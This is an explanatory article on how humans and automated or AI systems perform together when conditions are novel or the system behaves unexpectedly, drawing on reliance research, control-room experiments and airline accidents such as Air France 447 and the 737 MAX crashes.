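# How humans and AI systems perform together in novel conditions and when the AI behaves unexpectedly

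## What a human-machine team is and how its performance is measured

A human-machine team is one or more people and an automated or AI system, judged by their combined output. Examples are a radiologist reading scans with a detection program, a pilot using an autopilot, and an office worker supervising an AI agent (an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, with little human input at each step). Psychologists and engineers have studied such teams for decades, at first under the heading of automation. Most of the time, the situation is familiar to both partners. Their work is harder in novel conditions, which are situations unlike those the AI's makers built or trained it for, or unlike those its human partners have practised. It is also harder when the AI behaves unexpectedly, meaning that it does or outputs something its human partner did not anticipate, whether right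 or wrong.

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models* reserves the word "team" for partners who depend on one another in pursuing a common goal, which excludes equipment such as a soldier's map or helmet. It says that this does not make them equal. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects that calling software a teammate misleads users about what it can do, and he prefers words such as "supertools" that leave the human plainly in charge. The National Academies report also doubts the common assumption that a team will outperform either partner alone. In its judgement, that happens only if people can predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make good decisions using its input and control it in time.

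A human-AI team can face three separate problems: conditions that are new to the AI, conditions that are new to the person, and AI behavior that the person does not expect. Suppose a hospital uses an AI that reads chest X-rays. When the hospital replaces its scanner, the new images differ from those the AI learned from, though they may look ordinary to the radiologists. When the network fails, a young radiologist who has never worked without the AI faces a full list of patients. That situation is new to the radiologist, regardless of how competent the AI is. Even when everything is running normally, the AI might flag a patch that no radiologist would have considered suspicious, and it may well be right.

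These problems need different remedies. After the change of scanner, the danger is silent failure, an error the system makes without warning, and some extra doubt about its output would help. Doubt about the flagged patch, however, could leave a patient undiagnosed. The young radiologist needs practice. In real incidents these problems often occur together, which is one reason people disagree afterwards about what went wrong.

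### How reliance goes wrong

Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or missing what it missed, despite other available evidence. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its actual reliability warrants. The two overlap, but Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and complacency to missing advice. They studied the first failure after a long run of correct operation, when both are most likely to do harm. Complacency also depends a good deal on workload, because people with several tasks look least often at the one that seems never to fail. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) says complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

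The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of awareness and skill in people who only watch a machine, which slows them when they must take over. A NASA presentation on the subject gives the general rule that the higher the degree of automation, the greater the benefits while it works and the greater the problems when it fails.

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Trust is an attitude, and Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, distinguish it from reliance, the behaviour of accepting or overriding what the AI recommends. A person short of time may rely on a system without trusting it much. Trust is difficult to calibrate because a system's reliability can change with the situation. Someone who has learned over a thousand cases that a system is right nine times in ten has well-calibrated trust for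 cases of that kind. If the system is right only six times in ten on a different batch, the same trust is badly calibrated. It would help to have a sense of the system's error boundary, which Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe as knowing the answer to "When does the AI err?" People mostly learn that boundary from cases they have already seen, so their sense of it is likely to be vaguest for new cases.

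### The arithmetic of accepting and rejecting advice

Take a task with two possible answers, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". The AI gives its answer and a person accepts or rejects it. Then

team accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

where p is the AI's accuracy, a is the share of right advice that the person accepts, and r is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. The first term counts the cases in which the AI was right and the person went along. The second counts the cases in which the AI was wrong and the person caught it. With two options, rejecting a wrong answer yields the right one automatically. With more options the person still has to find the right answer, so the formula gives only an upper limit.

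Suppose a person working alone is right 75% of the time, on both familiar and novel cases. The AI is right on 90% of familiar cases and 60% of novel ones. On both kinds of case, the person accepts 95% of the AI's right advice and rejects 40% of its wrong advice. The team scores 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 89.5% on familiar cases and 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 73% on novel ones, where the person would have done better without the AI.

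One training course could raise scepticism, a general readiness to reject AI output whether or not it is correct. Another could raise discernment, the ability to tell correct output from incorrect, so that a person accepts correct output and rejects incorrect output.

| | a | r | Familiar cases | Novel cases | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | – | – | 75% | 75% | – |
| AI alone | – | – | 90% | 60% | – |
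| Team before training | 0.95 | 0.40 | 89.5% | 73% | 1.4 |
| Team with more scepticism | 0.90 | 0.55 | 86.5% | 76% | 1.4 |
| Team with more discernment | 0.95 | 0.60 | 91.5% | 81% | 1.9 |

Scepticism raises the team's performance just above that of the person alone on novel cases, but lowers it by three points on familiar ones. The trainee rejects another 5% of the right advice and catches another 15% of the wrong advice, which with these numbers helps only where the AI's accuracy is below 75%. Discernment helps wherever the AI makes any errors. An evaluation that counted only the planted errors trainees caught would miss this difference. Both courses would look successful, because the catch rate would rise from 40% to 55% with scepticism and to 60% with discernment.

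### Why scepticism and discernment differ

Signal detection theory, which describes how people tell a signal from noise under uncertainty, puts a number on the difference. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who oversee AI, and Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built on that work to study people who take AI advice. Imagine that each piece of advice leaves a person with an impression of how sound it is. Right advice leaves a better impression on average than wrong advice, with plenty of scatter in both, and the person accepts whatever passes some threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and shown in the last column of the table, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. It follows from the two rates:

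d′ = z(a) − z(1 − r)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, and the formula assumes that the scatter is equally wide for right and wrong advice. A separate measure, c = −½ [z(a) + z(1 − r)], describes the threshold and is negative when the person leans towards accepting advice.

Before training, d′ is 1.64 − 0.25, or about 1.4. For the sceptical trainee it is 1.28 + 0.13, still about 1.4, while c has risen from −0.95 to −0.58. This trainee needs more convincing before accepting any advice but is no better at telling right advice from wrong. For the discerning trainee, d′ is 1.64 + 0.25, or about 1.9. A person with a d′ of zero accepts right and wrong advice equally often, so no threshold can make the team outperform an AI that is better than chance. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes a related argument that evaluations focused on accuracy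 and agreement with the AI do not show whether a design has shifted people's threshold.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 judgements on subjects ranging from skin cancer to fake hotel reviews. The AI was right 77% of the time. When it disagreed with a person's own view, people adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a high threshold for accepting the AI's answer. People mostly kept their own opinion whether or not the AI was right, which is not what the term "automation bias" suggests.

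That 0.4 is not directly comparable with the 1.4 in the table, because Berger and colleagues count only the cases in which the person and the AI disagreed at first. Suppose people always keep an answer the AI agrees with, and the person and the AI err independently. A person who is right 75% of the time and behaves like the average participant in their study then accepts 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.34 = 83.5% of all right advice and rejects 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of all wrong advice, so the same behaviour gives a d′ of about 1.2. Published measures also differ in which cases they count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, gives over-reliance as the share of initial disagreements in which a right first answer turned wrong because of AI advice, so a figure for over-reliance is hard to interpret without the rule for counting it. The set-up also matters because, as Schoeffer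 and colleagues point out, people who commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may anchor on it, and many real jobs include no such first step.

A low r can also result from a lack of information rather than bad judgement. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance, accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, conflates two tasks: forming a correct belief about how likely the AI is to be right, and choosing well given that belief. A person who knows only that the AI is right nine times in ten, and has no other clue, does best to accept everything. That person's r is zero, and raising it would take better information rather than more care.

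Berger and colleagues simulated an arrangement that doesn't rely on people to tell when the AI is right. A person and the AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides when they disagree. This was more accurate than ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. It did 10.4 points better than ordinary advice when the AI was right and 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. If those two differences held elsewhere, the arrangement would lose its advantage once the AI's accuracy fell to about 53%. An AI in ordinary use should easily exceed that, but not every AI would on unfamiliar cases.

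### What experiments find on average

Researchers call it complementarity, or synergy, when a team does better than either the human or the machine alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest attempt to find out how often this happens with conventional AI. It covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. A search of three databases found 5,126 papers, of which 74 qualified, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. Each effect size is a Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. This puts different measures, such as accuracy in diagnosis and error in price forecasts, on the same scale. Because many experiments supplied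 several effect sizes, the statistical model treats results from the same experiment as related.

The teams did clearly better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The second figure looks more reliable, because tests found no sign of publication bias in it. They did suggest that journals favour studies in which AI helps people, so the 0.64 may be somewhat too high.

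Results varied widely between experiments, and part of the variation is explained by the type of task and by which partner performed better alone. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, teams performed worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing or making images, the estimate was positive (g = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Which partner was better alone mattered more than the type of task. When the person was better than the AI, the team outperformed both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the team performed well below the AI alone (g = −0.54).

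Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study, which used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate in both. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the team 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the team 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine, the skill called discernment above. The meta-analysis did not test this hypothesis.

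Most of those experiments predate the spread of generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) includes generative systems, using a pipeline of AI agents to find, screen and code new studies. By October 2026 it held 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As before, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35), although only 171 effect sizes allow the second comparison. Teams outperformed people by a wide margin only where the AI was the stronger partner, so the new data do not clearly support the earlier, encouraging result for people who are better than their AI. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the pipeline, so the data probably contain some coding errors.

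### Why these averages do not settle novel cases

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) sets out the standard formal definition of complementarity, as a yes-or-no property of a team relative to a particular task and dataset. The dependence on the dataset is easy to overlook. If one case in twenty in the worked example is novel, the team averages 88.7% before any training, against 88.5% for the AI alone and 75% for the person alone, so it meets the definition. Yet the team does half a percentage point worse than the AI alone on familiar cases, and two points worse than the person alone on novel ones. A test of 200 such cases would contain about ten novel ones, far too few to reveal the problem even to someone looking for it.

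The 2024 result was that teams do well when the person is the better partner, which is often the case in conditions unfamiliar to the AI. I think any reassurance this offers about those conditions is mostly false, or at least unjustified.

 

In those experiments the AI was the weaker partner throughout, and people could adjust to that. In novel conditions, a system that used to be the stronger partner becomes the weaker one, usually without warning, and people keep the habits that worked before. This happens in the worked example, where the team still loses even though the person is 15 points better than the AI on novel cases.

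The experiments were also too short to form such habits. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) recoded all 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session, no practice trials, a median of 30 trials and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only ten papers included feedback. When people received both feedback and explanations from the AI, the estimated effect relative to the better partner working alone was positive (g = 0.30, though the interval included zero). With explanations but no feedback, it was clearly negative (g = −0.31). These are comparisons between studies, since none of the 74 papers varied feedback experimentally, but they suggest that the averages understate what people could learn to do. The reanalysis has no data on whether such learning would carry over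 to cases unlike those that produced the feedback.

An accuracy score also counts all errors equally. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that in fields such as radiology and bail decisions, a rare mistake can have extremely serious consequences, and that it may make sense to keep a person involved to prevent a few of these mistakes even if average accuracy falls. Novel cases are a likely source of such mistakes.

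A direct test has to have people and AI work together on cases where the AI is likely to fail, and report a and r separately for those cases. Some researchers have done this by giving decision aids data unlike their training data, and one group tested nurses working with an AI whose predictions were sometimes misleading.

### When a team can beat both partners

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) restates two impossibility results that Donahue and colleagues proved in 2022. Both assume that a task divides into types of case, each with its own error rate for the person and for the algorithm. Complementarity is impossible if those error rates are the same across all types, or if one partner is never worse than the other on any type. Neither condition holds in the worked example, because the AI is better on familiar cases and the person is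 better on novel ones. Sending each type to its better partner would give 90% accuracy on familiar cases and 75% on novel ones. If one case in twenty is novel, the average is 89.3%, less than a point above the AI alone, even though the gain on novel cases is 15 points. A person who can also tell right from wrong advice within each type can do better still, as the table shows with 91.5% on familiar cases and 81% on novel ones.

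*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) derives a limit on team performance from the correlation between the partners' errors, which is zero if they err independently and one if they always err on the same cases. Some rule for combining the partners' answers and confidence levels can beat the better partner if and only if this correlation is below a critical value. For two equally accurate partners who are only slightly better than chance, the critical value is roughly equal to their accuracy, so about 0.5. It shrinks as the number of possible answers grows, and with ten options it is a third of the value for two.

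A team can also gain more when one partner's confidence tracks its correctness better than the other's does. The possible gain grows roughly with the square root of that difference. An AI that is unsure when it is likely to be wrong can therefore help a team more than a more accurate AI that is always sure.

The paper checks the threshold against 4,000 pairings of people and image classifiers. The 2,153 pairs below it gained 4.2% in accuracy on average over the better partner, while the 1,847 pairs above it gained 0.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. These results decently support the idea that shared mistakes limit what a team can gain. The exact threshold deserves less confidence, because the simple formula holds only near chance and the published proof is a sketch. According to one line of the theorem, every rule performs strictly worse than the better partner once the correlation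 passes the critical value. That cannot be right, because the rule "always follow the better partner" performs exactly as well as that partner.

In novel conditions, the assumptions matter more than the formula. Guo and colleagues model fixed rules that merge two finished answers, and they exclude discussion that could lead the partners to an answer neither had at the start. They also assume that each partner's confidence carries usable information about whether it is right, and that this does not change over time. They name overconfident language models as a case their bounds do not cover. A silent failure violates the same assumption, because the AI's confidence stays high while its accuracy drops. The correlation between the partners' errors can also change. If the new scanner's images mislead the AI but not the radiologist, their mistakes overlap less and the team has more to gain. If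 the images mislead both, the AI's second opinion adds very little.

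## Control-room operators whose automation fails

In a chemical plant or a power station, automatic controllers run most of the process while a few operators watch, ready to step in. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that engineers automate whatever they know how to automate, which leaves operators with the rare, hard cases, and that automation also takes away the everyday practice that would have prepared them for those cases.

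An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so someone who once ran the plant well but has since only watched it may be a beginner again. Operators also tend to take over when something is already wrong and the process needs unusual handling. An out-of-practice operator then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

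Knowledge fades in much the same way, since people best remember what they use often. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack those skills. An operator also needs to know what the process is currently doing. In manually run plants, operators would come in fifteen to thirty minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, which someone who has to take over within seconds can't do.

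Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can replace this watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

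As one remedy, Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or giving them simulator practice if that is impractical. But no simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than set responses. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

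*Ironies of Automation* draws on scattered studies and engineering experience and reports no experiment of its own. Later researchers tested its claims about monitoring automation and taking over from it, mostly in separate experiments.

### Noticing the failure

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation with three simultaneous tasks. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel in several tanks by hand, while an automatic routine watched four gauges and corrected any that drifted out of range. Gauges drifted sixteen times in every ten-minute block, and the routine missed some of these malfunctions. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice and press a key. The experimenters had told all participants that the routine was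 not completely reliable.

The routine caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for some participants and 9 of the 16 for others. For the rest, it alternated between those two levels from block to block. People with the alternating routine were soon catching over 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Detection stayed low among those with a constant routine, and the difference between the groups was significant in every block except the first. When the experimenters switched the routine off for the last twenty minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer malfunctions than the alternating group.

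Whether the constant routine was good or poor made no significant difference. By the end of the tenth block, someone whose routine missed seven malfunctions per block had faced 70 misses, compared with 45 for someone with the alternating routine. Seeing many failures was therefore not enough to keep people watching. The researchers' explanation is that people form an opinion of an unchanging system early on and then stop revising it.

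*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments of this kind with 40 people, in which the gap opened after about 20 minutes. When people only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently whether or not the reliability varied. This suggests that competing work, more than the tedium of watching, caused the missed failures. However, the sessions lasted only half an hour, and in the 1992 version even the better routine failed twice every ten minutes. An operator whose automation fails once a year has a much harder job, and these experiments provide little evidence of how well anyone could do it.

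### Taking over

An operator who notices a failure must still handle it well. In an experiment published in 1995, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice from stored rules, and the system then failed. People with lower situation awareness, meaning a poorer grasp of what was happening and what would follow, took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control they had kept beforehand also mattered. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) note in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that such results encouraged the view that a medium degree of automation is best, because it helps with the work while keeping the person involved.

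A 2014 meta-analysis tested this view on 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. It divided tasks into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it covered later stages or did more of the work within a stage. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked each experiment's conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, then correlated the two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1.

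More automation was associated with better routine performance (an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments), but also with worse performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34 across nine) and with lower situation awareness (−0.29 across eleven). Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, since taller trees fall farther. No medium degree of automation stood out as safe, because each increase seemed to bring some benefit and some risk. Rank correlations show only the direction of an effect, so a plant's managers cannot use these figures to estimate how much slower a takeover would be.

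The harm appeared to be concentrated at the step from analysing information to choosing an action. Among experiments that compared systems on either side of that step, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. The proposed explanation is that people who still choose their own actions keep a working understanding of the system. This is plausible, but the correlation is weak evidence for it because only two of the six experiments that made this comparison measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from the same Berlin laboratory.

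Manzey and colleagues ran one of those two studies and found the harm one step later. They asked 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Some had no help with faults. The others had one of three aids: one that diagnosed the fault, one that also listed the actions to take, or one that carried out those actions once the student confirmed them. The students with the last aid were the ones who had trouble returning to manual control. The safest conclusion is that the risk rises somewhere between giving people a diagnosis and doing the job for them.

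There are exceptions. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar simulation, in which people took over better after working with an aid that acted on its own unless they vetoed it. Participants seem to have used the veto period to check the aid's diagnoses, although differences in time pressure between the conditions make the result hard to interpret. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (*Ergonomics*, 1999) tested several intermediate levels of automation in a dynamic control task. Under the meta-analysis's ranking of those levels, the degree of automation had practically no relation to recovery after a failure.

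Most participants in this research were students. Jamieson and Skraaning studied qualified operators in realistic simulators and found only weak evidence for the trade-off. They doubt that the 18 experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simple experiments. Critics answered that Jamieson and Skraaning's study lacked statistical power, had measurement problems and gave too little weight to what the expert operators said about their experience. A null result from a study with low power is weak evidence against the trade-off. Still, the student experiments are a poor guide to how large the effect would be in a trained crew.

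Bainbridge's suggestion that operators regularly take manual control has some experimental support. In another experiment in the 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues had people do the three flight tasks by hand for ten minutes, then with one task automated for ten, then by hand again, and repeated the cycle four times. People did not perform significantly worse after returning to manual control than they had before. However, only six people worked with each automated task, and they returned to manual control on schedule rather than after a breakdown.

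### Practising with failures

None of the 18 experiments gave people practice with automation failures beforehand. The Berlin laboratory tested such practice in its life-support simulation. When a fault occurs, an automated aid raises an alarm, gives a diagnosis and lists the actions to take. The operator can verify the diagnosis by looking at tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears after ten seconds, so the log shows what the operator looked at before accepting the aid's advice.

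In the laboratory's earlier work, all trainees were told that the aid could fail, and some also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. Those who had seen it fail checked its diagnoses more thoroughly afterwards, though not completely. They didn't look at the readings any more often while the aid was silent, which is when the readings would show a fault the aid had missed.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested the opposite kind of failure. They recruited 24 engineering students and later excluded one for not following the procedure. The students first spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid and were warned that it could fail and that they should cross-check. The aid worked perfectly on all ten training faults for half of the students but missed two for the other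 half, and the experimenter told that group about the misses.

The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, gave no alarm for the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
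| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The 80% in the table is an example of the first-failure effect, in which people perform worst when a system fails for the first time after a long reliable run. A warning in words did not prevent it, but one real failure during the test brought the warned group almost level with the people who had practised. The groups were small (the percentages correspond to about 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11), but the difference at the first missed fault was too large to attribute to chance.

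The practice did not help participants catch the wrong diagnosis, which about three-quarters of each group followed. In earlier work from the same laboratory that included wrong diagnoses in training, Manzey and colleagues reported that 21% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis. Practice with wrong diagnoses may explain part of that gap, but only some of the earlier participants had it, and their wrong diagnosis may have been easier to catch.

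Most of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked too little. On the first nine faults they had looked at 49% of the relevant readings on average, compared with 89% among those who caught the error. But about a fifth of those who followed it had looked at everything they needed to prove it wrong, so more checking would not have helped them. From a second experiment, Manzey and colleagues suggest that a person can see the contradictory reading and discount it in favour of the aid, or look at it without taking it in. They also found that complacency and automation bias did not depend on how much of the job the aid did, so leaving people to carry out the repair themselves is unlikely to protect them from a bad diagnosis.

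### Does the practice carry over?

Bahner and colleagues conclude that practice with a failure affects only how people handle that kind of failure. Missed faults in training made people watch more closely for missed faults, and wrong diagnoses in training made people check diagnoses, but neither made them more careful in the other respect. The researchers see something desirable in this, because people distrusted only the part of the aid that had failed them. The experiment cannot show whether anyone became better at telling correct diagnoses from wrong ones, because each person met only one wrong diagnosis and Bahner and colleagues do not report how often people rejected correct ones.

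A follow-up in 2016 compared both kinds of practice in one experiment and tested participants a week after training. The 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with an aid that never failed, sometimes misdiagnosed faults or sometimes missed them. In the three-hour test, everyone met both kinds of failure. Automation bias was very high when people who had trained with an aid that missed faults met a wrong diagnosis, which agrees with the Berlin result. Wrong diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did. Different training produced different levels of trust in the aid, but those differences disappeared during the test.

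Bahner and colleagues advise letting trainees experience failures of every function the aid performs. This is feasible for an aid that only raises alarms and names causes, because a trainer can make both functions fail. But this training does not solve Bainbridge's problem of faults that nobody foresaw. Sauer, Burkolter and colleagues approached that problem by teaching operators general rules of thumb to prepare them for unfamiliar faults in a simulated process (*The effects of heuristic rule training on operator performance*).

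It is also uncertain how far these results apply to AI-based control-room aids. In the life-support experiments, the experimenters planted the wrong diagnoses, and the readings always contained the evidence against them. An operator advised by a machine-learning system may not have such good independent evidence, and the system's errors may not map onto separate functions that a trainer can rehearse. Van Paassen (2024) argues that operators will still need simulator training for automation and equipment failures after AI arrives in the workplace. In 2025, researchers working on adaptive automation, which shifts tasks between person and machine as conditions change, still took the 2014 trade-off as their starting point. Their reliance on it shows how widely the field accepts the finding, but does not test it with AI.

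## Airline pilots surprised by flight automation

Airline pilots regularly practise failures in realistic simulators, which few of the people in the control-room experiments had done. Even so, pilots can still lose control of an aircraft when its automation behaves unexpectedly. Three accidents of this kind between 2009 and 2019 killed 574 people. Each began with a false sensor reading, and the crew had only minutes to work out what was wrong.

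Much of an autopilot's behaviour depends on its mode. Mode confusion occurs when a pilot believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. An Airbus A320 hit a mountain near Strasbourg in 1992, probably because its crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and instead set a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The same knob set either value, depending on the mode. Pilots can also be surprised by a function they have never heard of, or by an autopilot that disconnects just as something goes wrong and leaves them flying by hand.

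Startle is a short, involuntary reaction to something intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is the discovery that events do not match one's expectations, and it can last much longer. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) describe recovery from surprise as a search for a new "frame", a mental picture the pilot uses to decide where to look and how to interpret the readings. Without a frame, the readings may no longer make sense, which raises stress and makes the search harder.

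### Air France 447

On the night of 31 May 2009, an Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. About three and a half hours later, it was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. According to the final report of the French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, ice crystals then probably blocked the pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. Their speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected.

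The flight controls also switched from "normal law", in which computers keep the pilot from stalling the aircraft, to "alternate law", which lacks that protection. A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep, and pilots recover by lowering the nose.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The copilot in the right seat takes control and raises the nose. The stall warning sounds briefly, twice. |
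| 11 s | The other copilot says that they have lost the speeds. The nose rises to 11 degrees within ten seconds. |
| 31 s | The left speed display is correct again. The aircraft is near 37,000 feet and still climbing. |
| 46 s | The stall warning starts to sound continuously. The pilot adds thrust and keeps raising the nose. |
| About 1 min | All three speed displays agree. The aircraft peaks at about 38,000 feet. |
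| About 1 min 40 s | The captain returns and the stall warning stops. The aircraft is falling at 10,000 feet per minute. |
| 4 min 23 s | The aircraft hits the sea. |

On Air France Flight 447, the left speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The crew had consistent airspeeds again after about a minute, so the original fault can't explain why they failed to recover. The BEA lists the copilot's nose-up inputs among the causes, along with the crew's failure to connect the loss of airspeed with the right procedure. Nobody on board diagnosed the stall. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* notes that the pilots never mentioned the stall warning, which sounded for 54 seconds.

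The stall warning then became misleading. The aircraft's computers discard angle-of-attack readings when the measured speed is very low, so the warning stopped while the stall was at its deepest. Half a minute later the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid again, and the warning returned. A pilot who judged by the sound alone would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake.

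Neither copilot had any high-altitude training in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Airbus and Air France already knew about the probes' weakness, and work to replace them had begun two days before the accident. The European regulator had studied the icing problem and decided not to require new probes.

### The 737 MAX

On the Boeing 737 MAX, a false reading activated an automated system, rather than disconnecting the automation as it had on the Air France flight. Boeing gave the MAX larger engines, which tended to push the nose further up when the angle of attack was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail.

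*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how MCAS worked. The system moved the stabiliser to push the nose down, but only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and the angle of attack was above a threshold. Pilots could stop it with the electric trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the stabiliser. If the angle of attack still read high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. It relied on a single sensor, so if that sensor stuck at a high value, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly. The flight manual and the pilots' training did not cover MCAS.

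The first crew to encounter this fault survived it, on a Lion Air 737 MAX flight from Denpasar to Jakarta on 28 October 2018. A newly replaced sensor read about 20 degrees too high, and the crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem. The captain then used two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, and the pilots adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. After landing, they reported some of the alerts but did not mention using the cutout switches or the activation of the stick shaker, a device that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The official list of contributing factors, reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, includes this omission because it deprived the mechanics and the next crew of useful information.

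The next crew took off the following morning. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted and went on for most of the flight, while alerts showed that the left and right instruments disagreed about speed and altitude. The captain called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and the first officer spent several minutes finding and reading the checklist. Meanwhile, MCAS activated more than twenty times in six minutes. The captain kept countering it with the trim switches, then handed over the controls without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer trimmed too briefly and pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force, but the nose kept dropping and the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

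Nine days later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered a change to the flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators required airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training.

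Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Shortly after take-off the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees above the right sensor's, and set off the same combination of alerts. After the second MCAS activation the pilots discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, as the new instructions said. But they had not first trimmed the nose all the way back up, so they had to keep pulling hard to stay level. The engines were still at take-off thrust, and according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, opposing the nose-down force became harder and eventually impossible. About half a minute before impact the recorder shows two short electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the trim back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

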